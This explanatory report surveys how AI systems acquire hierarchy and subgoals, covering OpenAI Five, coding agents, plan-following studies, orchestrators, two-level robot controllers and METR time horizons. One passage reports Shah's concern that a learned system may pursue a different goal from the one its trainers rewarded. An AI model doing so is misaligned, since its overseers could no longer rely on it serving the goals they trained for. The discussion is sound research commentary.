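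Reusing old data could also have reduced the experience needed, but it worked badly. When the program trained on each piece of data two or three times instead of once, learning took about twice as long, and at eight times the program sometimes failed to become competent. Using data only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning. OpenAI acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. It saw a partial solution in training a robot hand entirely in simulation and then running the result on a real one.

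A program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of about its own strength, so its exploration leads to wins often enough for it to learn at every stage. A founder has no such opponent, and their first competitor may be a company with ten thousand employees.

The game's publisher, however, changed the rules several times during the ten months, once shortly before the match with OG. OpenAI's engineers developed ways to enlarge or alter the network without losing its skill, and used them more than twenty times. So a flat learner can keep up with changing conditions, at least when it can first practise under the new ones for thousands of years' worth of games.

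### Built in or learned

Russell and Rohin Shah disagree about where hierarchy in machines will come from. In 2022, three years after the match with OG, Russell wrote that it seemed too optimistic to expect general-purpose AI from more data or computing power alone. He thought AI would probably return within a decade to systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw images and sound. He said the parts need not be written by hand, and compared them to science, which consists of well-defined pieces of knowledge that people learned from data.

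*Human Compatible* lists the discovery of hierarchy among the conceptual breakthroughs AI needs, along with cumulative learning and deciding what to think about next. In a review of the book, Rohin Shah wrote that he could imagine powerful AI systems coming from learning alone, without these breakthroughs. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind implicitly believed this too. On this view, nobody has to invent an algorithm for hierarchy, because a network trained on enough long tasks will develop whatever hierarchy it needs.

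OpenAI Five supports Shah's side, because its developers expected to need a new algorithm and didn't. But they supplied much of what a hierarchy would have provided, through the points for towers and the fixed lists of items to buy. The subgoals that Kobayashi and colleagues found in their sequence models also support Shah, though the recorded agents were already pursuing those subgoals.

Russell also bases his case on efficiency, which the match with OG did not test. He argues that deep learning needs far more data than a person to reach the same level, and that prior knowledge is essential for learning reliably from a few examples. A professional who has played eight hours a day for ten years has a little over three years of continuous practice, less than a ten-thousandth of OpenAI Five's.

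The disagreement also matters in practice, because engineers who build the hierarchy in can look up which subgoal the system is pursuing, but if a network has learned the hierarchy, they need tools like Raiman and colleagues' decoders, which do not clearly distinguish plans from forecasts. Shah adds that a learned system may have an inner alignment problem, meaning that it pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. He suspects that the kind of system Russell expects would not have this problem.

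One way to test the two views is to see whether a flat learner needs less new experience for each additional long task. If it does, it is probably building up reusable skills, whatever their form. OpenAI Five gave mixed results. It could play on a team with people, although it had trained only with copies of itself, and its training hardly slowed when the number of heroes rose from 5 to 18. But when OpenAI tried up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks of training, and OpenAI went back to 17 for the match.

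## Subgoals in language-model agents

If a network can develop its own hierarchy by training on long tasks, as Shah expects, language-model agents are a natural place to look for one. Premise 4 is also mainly about these agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the model, which chooses what to do next, and the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. Many harnesses have a planner and an executor, a split that Chen and colleagues trace to options and to the managers and workers of feudal reinforcement learning. An agent may therefore have a hierarchy in the software around the model, in the text the model writes, in both or in neither.

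### One bug fix at four levels

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 attempts by language-model agents to repair real open-source software. Each agent normally starts with a bug report and a plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fixed one bug in nine steps:

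| Subtask | Steps |
|---|---|
| Find the code | 1: open the file nanops.py |
| Reproduce the bug | 2–3: write a test and run it |
| Patch the code | 4: edit the file |
| Validate the patch | 5–7: write a broader test and run it |
| Patch again | 8: edit the file to handle unusual cases |
| Validate again | 9: run the broader test again |

Each step is a tool call, a command that the model writes as a string of tokens and the harness carries out. In the harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the editing tool takes the file's location, the exact text to replace and the new text. A one-line change might take 60 tokens. If each of the nine steps took 300 tokens, including the model's reasoning, the repair would have a horizon of 6 subtasks, 9 tool calls or 2,700 tokens, depending on what counts as a decision.

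The model always works at the bottom level. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. Training is usually flat too. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most reinforcement learning methods treat a language-model agent as a policy that picks one action per turn, and that a run can contain tens of thousands of tokens before any useful feedback arrives. GRPO, the usual method, gives every step in a run the same credit.

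But unlike Russell's muscle commands, these tokens are words. "Reproduce the bug" is an abstract step that programmers invented, and the model learned it from their writing, much as a student inherits the idea of doing a PhD. Once written, the phrase becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can serve the same purpose as the subgoal that a manager passes to a worker.

Tool calls are also extended actions. A command of a dozen tokens that starts a set of tests may set off millions of machine operations, none of which the model chooses. Such a command is close to an option in the sense of Sutton and colleagues, and by Klissarov and colleagues' definition, an agent that uses such commands isn't flat. Premise 4 therefore has to rest on a narrower claim, either that the written steps don't really guide the later ones or that training gives the agent no credit for choosing them well.

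### Separate credit for a written subgoal

Peng and colleagues tried to fix the credit problem directly. In one of their examples, from the text-based household tasks in ALFWorld, the agent has to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. An agent with ordinary training may head for the cabinet before picking up the cup.

In HiPER, the model writes three things at every turn, in a fixed order. It writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal in its own words, then an action. After KEEP, it copies the old subgoal, so "clean the cup" can stay in force while the agent walks to the sink and turns on the tap. The probability of a turn in which the model switches is

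P(switch | situation, old subgoal) × P(new subgoal | situation) × P(action | situation, new subgoal)

and the middle factor drops out when the model keeps its subgoal. One language model writes all of this token by token, so HiPER is as flat in its output as any other. The hierarchy is in the format and in the training, which gives each part its own credit:

- The action gets credit for how much better things go than expected under the current subgoal.
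- The subgoal gets credit for the whole stretch of turns during which it was in force, which the method treats as one long step, as with options.
- The decision to keep or switch gets credit for the difference between starting a new subgoal and continuing with the old one.

The credit for the last of these is

(q − β) × (V_new − V_old)

where q is 1 for a switch and 0 for keeping, β is the probability the model gave to switching, and the two V's are the expected returns from a new subgoal and from the old one. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.5, and β is 0.4. Switching gets a credit of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and keeping gets −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the model becomes more likely to switch in that situation.

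Peng and colleagues also trained flat methods to write subgoals in the HiPER format, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of how HiPER assigns credit. One of these methods, GiGPO, gives additional credit to individual steps by comparing runs that pass through the same situation. The table gives ALFWorld success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Ordinary format | Format with subgoals |
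|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

HiPER extends PPO, so the PPO row is the fairest comparison. Writing subgoals added 13 points, and assigning credit separately to each level added another 14. The subgoal format did not help every method, and it hurt the untrained model, perhaps because such a small model has trouble following the instructions.

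With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, the simulated online shop. But two of the step-level credit methods described earlier did about as well with a model of the same size and no subgoals. Explicit subgoals therefore seem to be one of several good ways to assign credit on tasks of up to 50 steps.

### Subgoals that last one turn

In October 2026, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues reported a weakness in this design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*. When they trained smaller models with HiPER, the models replaced a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. The average subgoal in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns. A subgoal that lasts one turn only describes the next action, so the agents had become nearly flat again.

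Learned options shrink to single steps in much the same way. HiPER's credit for switching depends on the expected return, not on how long the subgoal has lasted. On about 15% of turns in ALFWorld, the models made the opposite mistake and kept a subgoal that had already lasted eight turns or more.

The researchers' remedy, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the credit for the keep-or-switch decision in either case. A deliberation cost only encourages longer options, while STAC discourages both switching too early and keeping a subgoal too long. The limit of eight turns comes from a rough calculation. A task allows 50 turns, and successful ALFWorld runs averaged between five and six subgoals, which gives each about nine turns. With STAC, the share of turns on which the model replaced a subgoal too early fell to 7% in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and the average ALFWorld subgoal lasted four turns.

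The researchers compared STAC with HiPER and two flat methods on two models, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about 1 billion). The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, using the best version of the model from each run.

| | ALFWorld, Qwen | WebShop, Qwen | ALFWorld, Llama | WebShop, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
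| GRPO (flat) | 37.5% | 44.7% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| GiGPO (flat) | 59.1% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| HiPER (hierarchical) | 83.3% | 61.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| STAC (hierarchical) | 91.4% | 69.3% | 52.1% | 17.6% |

Picking the best version of each model raises every method's scores. At the end of training, STAC scored 89.3% and 67.5% with Qwen, and 40.4% and 15.3% with Llama. HiPER scored 81.5% and 56.5% with Qwen, and 17.2% and 0% with Llama. Both flat methods also finished at 0% on WebShop with Llama.

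Much of STAC's gain came from tasks in which the agent has to fetch two objects, one after the other. With Qwen, success on these tasks rose from 23% to 81%. An agent that drops its subgoal halfway through fetching the first object is likely to lose track of where it is in the task.

These results come from very small models and only three seeds. The 95% confidence interval for STAC's advantage over HiPER on ALFWorld with Qwen runs from 0.2 to 16 points. HiPER's advantage over the flat methods on the same test is more secure, at 24 points or more. The researchers also did not test whether simply forbidding the model to replace a subgoal after one turn would have worked as well as STAC.

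Built-in subgoals might help larger models less, because those models already know more about how to divide up a task, but HiPER's results on ALFWorld show no sign of this up to 7 billion parameters. HiPER removed 59% of GiGPO's failures with 0.6 billion parameters, 65% with 1.5 billion and 72% with 7 billion. Its lead over GiGPO shrank from 24 points to 9 and then 7, but the scores were also approaching 100%, which left less room for improvement.

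By the end of one HiPER run, only 1.6% of outputs followed the required format, so the training software could rarely read the model's decisions to keep or switch subgoals. The agent still succeeded on 81% of tasks. Written subgoals may have helped this model learn without being necessary afterwards, which is roughly what Nachum and colleagues found for simulated robots.

### Written plans in larger models

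Larger models can usually write a sensible plan without special training, so the useful comparison is between the same model with and without a plan. Fan and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes a plan with a tool called update_plan, and the harness adds the current plan to the model's input at every turn so that it doesn't get lost among old test results. They tested four models with 30 to 550 billion parameters on two sets of programming tasks.

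For the weaker models, planning raised both success and cost, because it kept them going long enough to attempt an edit. For the stronger models, planning hardly changed success but lowered cost, mostly because they stopped rechecking finished work. The experiment removed only the written plan and the instructions to keep one. A strong model can still plan in its reasoning before each step, so the written plan's small effect on success is not evidence that the model works without subgoals.

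*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) studies agents that write programs for graphics processors over several rounds. Plans that ignored the results of earlier rounds made performance worse. Plans based on those results helped weaker models but had little effect on strong ones.

The quality of a plan can matter more than having one. *DCAS* (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter coding model plans from different sources and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The model fixed 42.8% of the bugs without a plan, about 48% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. A stronger model's plan may contain part of the solution, such as which file to change, so some of the extra gain may come from better diagnosis of the bug rather than better division of the task.

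Liu and colleagues found that all four models they tested fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse, because they mostly went through the usual phases anyway. The researchers think the models had learned this workflow in training. Models often did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Repeating the full plan every five steps improved success for all four.

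Even the standard plan sometimes did harm. Each model reliably fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. In these cases, the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug first led the model to write a faulty test, and it then tried again and again to satisfy that test. The same model without the instruction went straight to a correct patch. (Liu and colleagues warn that it may have seen some of the solutions in training.)

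How much an agent should plan in advance probably depends on the task. Chen and colleagues describe a study of well-defined data tasks in which agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reconsidered after every step, and used a third to a half as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect that early commitment works less well in unpredictable environments, but say that nobody has tested this cleanly.

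### Whether agents follow the plans they write

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry out the task in the usual way, one action at a time, with the plan in their input. They counted a plan as followed if its steps happened in the planned order, with any number of other actions in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, the agents followed 12% to 45% of their plans, depending on the model and the task.

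The agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the few with more than ten. These figures are rough because it is often unclear whether an action carries out a given step. The program that counted followed plans agreed only modestly with two human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

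Oota and colleagues then changed the harness so that software, rather than the model, controlled the order of the work. In this hierarchical version, a lead model divides the task into subgoals, and the harness passes each one to a worker. The table compares the same models' success rates without a plan, with a plan in their input, and with the hierarchical harness.

| Task and model | No plan | Plan in the input | Hierarchical harness |
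|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 71.4% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 60.0% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

Putting a plan in the input made little difference, but the same models did much better when the harness enforced the subgoals. Among the 2026 studies of larger models, this is the best support for premise 4, since these agents wrote abstract steps and then mostly chose their actions one at a time. But the harness was a few hundred lines of ordinary software, so the improvement didn't require a new way of learning. The harness also completed whole plans less often than you would expect from the success rates. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, it completed every subgoal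 on only 37% of tasks, which means that many subgoals were unnecessary.

Plans that look good don't always work. Another model graded the plans from 0 to 3, and DeepSeek's plans in the middle column averaged 2.84, although the agent succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. Across individual ALFWorld tasks, the grade was almost unrelated to success.

Departing from a plan can also be sensible. Liu and colleagues measure how closely an agent follows one by combining three fractions: the share of planned phases it carries out, the share it starts in the right order, and how much of what it does belongs to the plan. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits the result without any tests gets

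(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test when the bug report already explained the problem, and to follow the plan more closely on harder bugs, where skipping tests is usually a mistake. As a result, its failed attempts scored slightly higher on following the plan than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest scores of the four models but lost the most when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. A plan can evidently influence an agent even if the agent doesn't follow it step by step. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models tended to patch the code and stop early.

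### Lead agents and their helpers

In some systems, a lead agent, often called an orchestrator, divides a task among helper agents and combines their results. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the orchestrator's design also determines whether it can overrule helpers, what the system keeps from one round to the next, and when the work stops. Each helper starts with its own instructions and history. A helper may use thousands of tokens to search a set of files, but the lead agent only makes one request, which is a temporal abstraction, and reads a short report, which is a state abstraction.

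The quality of the lead agent seems to matter more than that of the helpers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes tests on GAIA, a set of questions that require looking things up and using tools. With a lead agent of 8 billion parameters that reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0 with helpers of either 1.7 or 8 billion parameters and 23.6 with helpers of 32 billion. Without that reasoning, the score was much lower and helper size mattered more. All of these models are small and the scores are low, so a stronger lead agent might make better use of strong helpers.

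*PSE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It divides tool use into planning, choosing a tool and making the call, then tries different models at each stage. The choice of model mattered most for planning. Giving agents specialist tools and descriptions of previously successful workflows improved both tested models in all six subject areas. Like people, these agents benefited from abstract steps that someone else had worked out.

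*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, warns that a single lead agent can become a bottleneck as the number of helpers grows, and that its failure can bring down the whole system.

Some designs make the planner a helper instead. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent that calls a planner that cannot edit files. The planner writes its plan to a file, and the main agent shows it to the user for approval before working through the steps. If a test failure reveals a deeper problem, the main agent can call the planner again with the current state of the code. An earlier version switched the main agent into a planning mode, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and could not edit anything.

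An engineer at Anthropic built a team of three agents to write whole applications: a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that tests it. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program for making video games into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. The engineer had told it to describe the product and leave out the technical details, because a mistake in those would spread to everything that followed. Before each round, the generator and evaluator agreed on how to check that the work was finished, listing 27 criteria for the third round.

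The team cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent given the same request. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the team's game was playable, though it had a wall the player couldn't jump past. This was one comparison with one judge, but the engineer then tested the parts of the design by removing them one at a time.

When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into rounds, since the model could now keep a long build coherent on its own. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains more generally that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. The engineer kept the planner, however, because without it Opus 4.6 started building straight from the request and produced an application with fewer features.

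## Robots: from instruction to motor command

A coding agent can run tests by writing a command, but a robot that has settled on "pick up one slice of bread" still has to work out how to move its arm, and the bread may tear. Engineers can also use robots to test premise 4 directly, by giving the same task to a single network that turns a request straight into movement and to a system with a separate upper level.

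### A sandwich at two levels

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that handles requests such as making a vegetarian sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. The upper level is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. It uses the request and the latest camera pictures to write one short step, such as "pick up one slice of bread". The lower level is a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model trained further to output movements. It uses the step, the pictures and the current joint positions to produce a series of movements for the arms and grippers.

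A second later, the upper level receives new pictures and writes another step, often the same as the last. It also runs whenever the user speaks, so "that's all, no more" takes effect at once.

The lower level runs much faster. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the rate for a later Physical Intelligence system, in which one network does both jobs. Their robot has two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. The network sets 18 or 19 numbers, mostly target positions, 50 times a second, and simple controllers drive the motors toward them. That is at least

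18 × 50 = 900 numbers a second

compared with Russell's 6,400 muscle commands. Cleaning a kitchen for ten minutes takes 30,000 time steps. The steps in Shi and colleagues' recordings generally last one to three seconds, so the upper level would have to get through only 200 to 600 of them.

Black and colleagues write the division of labour as

P(movement, step | pictures, request) = P(movement | pictures, step) × P(step | pictures, request)

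The first factor on the right does not contain the request, so the lower level has no information about the pickle allergy. The upper level has to keep pickles out of every step it writes.

Like Russell's resource gatherers, the two upper levels do not plan in the strict sense, because neither has a separate model that predicts what a step will lead to.

Google DeepMind's upper-level model does more in advance. In an example from the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. The upper-level model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then writes a list of instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model splits each instruction into steps that last a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes into single motions, such as closing the gripper.

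*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same division in a system that controls an entire humanoid. Asked to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it over. The system can handle tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. The next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, also pairs a reasoning model with an action model.

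### Why the two levels learn from different data

The upper level needs facts about everyday objects, for example that ham is not vegetarian and that a paper cup is rubbish but a reusable plastic one is not. Text and pictures from the web contain many such facts. The lower level needs recordings of robots to learn movements like how far to close a gripper on a slice of cheese.

Shi and colleagues had people operate robots by remote control, then cut the recordings into short pieces with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". They trained the lower level on these recordings. For the upper level, they showed another vision-language model a picture and its label and had it invent a request that might have prompted that action, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The upper level then learned to predict the label from the request and the picture. A version trained without the invented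 requests ignored corrections and added forbidden ingredients.

Black and colleagues recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Experts also steered the robot in words, choosing each step while the lower level carried it out. These sessions made up only about 11% of the upper-level examples for mobile robots, but the system did significantly worse without them. Shurui Liu points out in the Stanford course notes *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of teaching takes little effort, because a person can correct the upper level with a sentence and leave the lower level alone.

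Both levels in these systems learn mainly by imitation, so the comparisons below test flat control rather than flat trial-and-error learning. Reinforcement learning has done better on shorter skills. *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025) describes two ways of learning to control a robot, by reinforcement learning in simulation and by imitation, and reports that such methods substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at walking and dexterous handling. Walking suits trial and error for robots and children alike, and simulating it requires little more than the robot's body and the ground. A simulated kitchen needs drawers, food and crockery that behave like real ones, and the reward for cleaning it comes at the end. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez note that engineers use demonstrations partly to avoid the exploration problem.

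### Task-and-motion planning

The MIT roboticists Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez favour an older approach that uses an explicit model. A task-and-motion planner searches for a sequence of steps and for the movements that carry them out, and each search constrains the other.

Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a box of sugar in the pantry. The task part proposes picking up the box, opening the door and placing the box on the shelf. Opening the door requires an empty hand, so the planner inserts a step to put the box down first. The motion part then looks for a place to put it. It rejects the floor in front of the pantry, because the door would hit the box, and any grasp that would jam the hand against the shelf above. If no movement works, the task part has to propose different steps, such as clearing the shelf.

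The method is meant to address the failure of refinement in the dishwasher example, where the abstract model left out the geometry. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez say that driving separates cleanly into levels, because a driver who has chosen the next intersection can forget the rest of the route. A plan for handling objects, however, generally must account for the properties of the objects and the robot. For example, a heavy box may require a wheelbarrow, which then limits the route.

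In its classical form, the planner needs people to write down when each action is possible and what it changes. It also needs the shapes of the objects and tests for conditions such as "the robot would hit the table if it stood there". Once written, these pieces combine freely. For example, combining a test for collisions with a test for keeping a plate level defines how to carry a sandwich across a room. But people can't write explicit rules for interpreting every camera image, so Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez want robots to learn many of the pieces separately. Planning also delays the robot's actions, and they would reduce this delay by storing solutions to common problems.

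The learned systems need no written list of effects, but people still supply their abstract steps. Black and colleagues had people label the subtasks in every recording that contained several. In both approaches, then, the hierarchy comes from people, who either write rules or provide examples.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue that learning general household behaviour with little built-in structure would take an intractable amount of experience, but they offer no experiment to support this. A month after the date on their chapter, Black and colleagues reported robots that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time in homes that were not in the training data. The jobs were simple, such as putting dishes in a sink, and labelled subtasks helped the system.

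### One policy against two levels

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful comparison. It tested an action model on the same tasks with and without an upper level that wrote its instructions. The simple version of the upper level received raw pictures, did not reason before answering, and took back control on a timer. The best version combined the settings that had done best in earlier tests, including reasoning, descriptions of which objects were touching, and a detector that reported when a step was complete.

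The simulated robot had two arms and a table of objects. It was tested on five tasks of each kind, with 200 attempts at each task and two minutes per attempt. A real robot was tested on putting fruit on plates of the same colour.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| Simple two-level system | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
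| Best two-level system | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

One short task was "put the banana in the bowl", and one indirect instruction was "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Four of the five long tasks involved moving only two objects, and the fifth involved moving three.

By a rough calculation, length alone explains only part of the single policy's trouble. If it moves one object successfully 69.6% of the time, it should move two 0.696² = 48% of the time and three 34% of the time, or about 46% on average over the five tasks. It managed 25%. The extra failures probably come from the instruction, since Hu and colleagues explain that such models train mainly on short recordings and have trouble with longer commands. The best two-level system did better than 46%, partly because it moved single objects more reliably and partly because it could retry after a mistake.

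The table's simulation results overstate how good the best version is, because it used contact information that a real robot lacks and settings the researchers had chosen using the same tasks. On a real robot, with only camera images, it still had a large advantage, though in only five trials. With different models and a different simulator, the three systems scored 43.3%, 70.0% and 83.8%.

The size of the upper model made little difference. When the upper models reasoned before answering, the smallest scored 58.2% on long tasks and the largest 53.1%. The lower model mattered more. An action model with 3 billion parameters scored 52.4%, and one with 1 billion scored 41.3%. In tests of small language-model agents on GAIA, by contrast, the lead agent mattered more than its helpers. A helper that searches files usually understands the request, whereas a robot's action model may fail to respond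 to a slightly reworded instruction.

After further training on demonstrations from the same simulator, the smaller action model's score on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. The researchers attribute the fall to the model following instructions less well after narrow training.

A single policy can also write its own steps before it moves. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports tests of such a policy on eight long tasks with real robots. The policy's average progress on a task was at most 44%, while the system with a separate upper model often got close to 80%. Some tasks required a web search, which the upper model handled, so part of the gap does not come from dividing up movements.

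Black and colleagues found a smaller role for explicit steps. Their system did best when it wrote out each subtask, and it beat a version in which an expert human chose the subtasks. But the second-best version wrote no subtasks while working and had only learned to predict them in training. A version never trained on subtasks did much worse. So a good part of the benefit came from training with subgoals, much as Nachum and colleagues' simulated robots needed hierarchy mainly while they were learning.

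*Dream What I Can* (2026) shows, with a fixed lower-level design, that pictures can be better subgoals than words. On a standard set of long simulated tasks, the single policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, a system with written subgoals 75.6%, and one with picture subgoals 91.2%. In a task of pushing a block into position, the figures were 58%, 62% and 86%. A picture shows where the block should end up, which a phrase such as "push it left" leaves open. Liu describes the choice of subgoal as a balance, because the lower level can't carry out one that is too abstract, and one that is too detailed leaves the upper level solving almost the whole problem itself.

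### When a good step fails

Black and colleagues' robot had persistent trouble with drawers with unfamiliar handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. "Open the drawer" is the right step if the forks belong there, but the plan fails if the gripper can't hold the handle. If the upper level receives new pictures every second, they will show a closed drawer, and it may repeat "open the drawer" indefinitely. Shi and colleagues say that their two levels learn about each other's abilities only through the training examples, and suggest telling the upper level how well the lower one carries out each command.

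The upper level can learn from experience which commands work. Hu and colleagues ran the system ten times on a task, had a model summarize which commands had worked, and added the summary to the upper level's input. The success rate on long tasks rose from 52.4% to 60.0%. A summary of the current attempt did not help.

An upper level that does not track the robot's situation can also write steps that make no sense. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, with no robot training, as the upper level, it sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was still full, and it once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". The same lower level performed almost flawlessly when a human expert wrote the steps.

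*Gemini Robotics 1.5* divides the failures of its two-level system by cause:

| | General-purpose upper model | Upper model trained for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Training the upper model for robots removed most of the planning errors, and then movements failed as often as plans did.

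The upper level can end a step at the wrong time because it misjudges what has happened. If it wrongly concludes that the robot is holding the cup, Liu explains, it continues from a state that the robot never reached. If it wrongly concludes that the robot has not yet picked up the cup, the robot may be stuck for good. Limited camera views make both mistakes easy. When a robot moves a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, no single camera may show the whole result, and the arm of Black and colleagues' robot sometimes hid the spill it was wiping.

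Hu and colleagues tested how errors in their step-completion detector affect success by deliberately corrupting its reports. A 10% error rate did no harm. At higher rates, false reports that a step was complete cut success sharply, because the upper level moved on to the next step too soon. False reports that a step was incomplete did less damage, but the researchers warn that the errors they introduced were independent from one moment to the next, whereas a real camera can keep producing errors while its view stays blocked.

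A timer that returns control to the upper level every eight seconds avoids the need for a detector. It scored 52.4% on long tasks, compared with 57.4% for a detector with access to the simulator's exact state. Having the upper level predict each step's duration scored only 43.5%, probably because the lower level's speed varies between attempts. Parada reports that Google DeepMind now also tests whether its upper model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help.

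Better motor control would remove some of these failures, and it is improving quickly. In *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, Constantin (July 2026) wrote that dexterity still lagged. Google DeepMind says the version it released in November has human-level dexterity. Hu and colleagues point out that a perfect action model would hardly need an upper level, since it could carry out any request directly. They think a model that is very good at short commands is more realistic, and they imitated one with a scripted controller that carried out almost any short command it could parse. With the full upper level, this robot succeeded on about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the upper level, such as its memory or its description of the scene, lowered the success rate, in the worst case to nearly zero.

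## How current systems do on long and open-ended tasks

Software agents, which don't have to handle physical objects, now finish far longer tasks than robots do. By late 2026, the best of them succeeded on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. But premise 3 of the argument concerns rare decisions and late results as well as task length, and current systems do much worse when nobody can check their work quickly.

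### Length in human working time

The figure of a working week comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and rates each task by how long people need for it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

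P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how many decisions they require. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, and they often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually. A week of human work may therefore involve fewer decisions for an agent. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only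 to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Two months earlier, she had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a forecast she now called much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and could often only guess how long people would need for them. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

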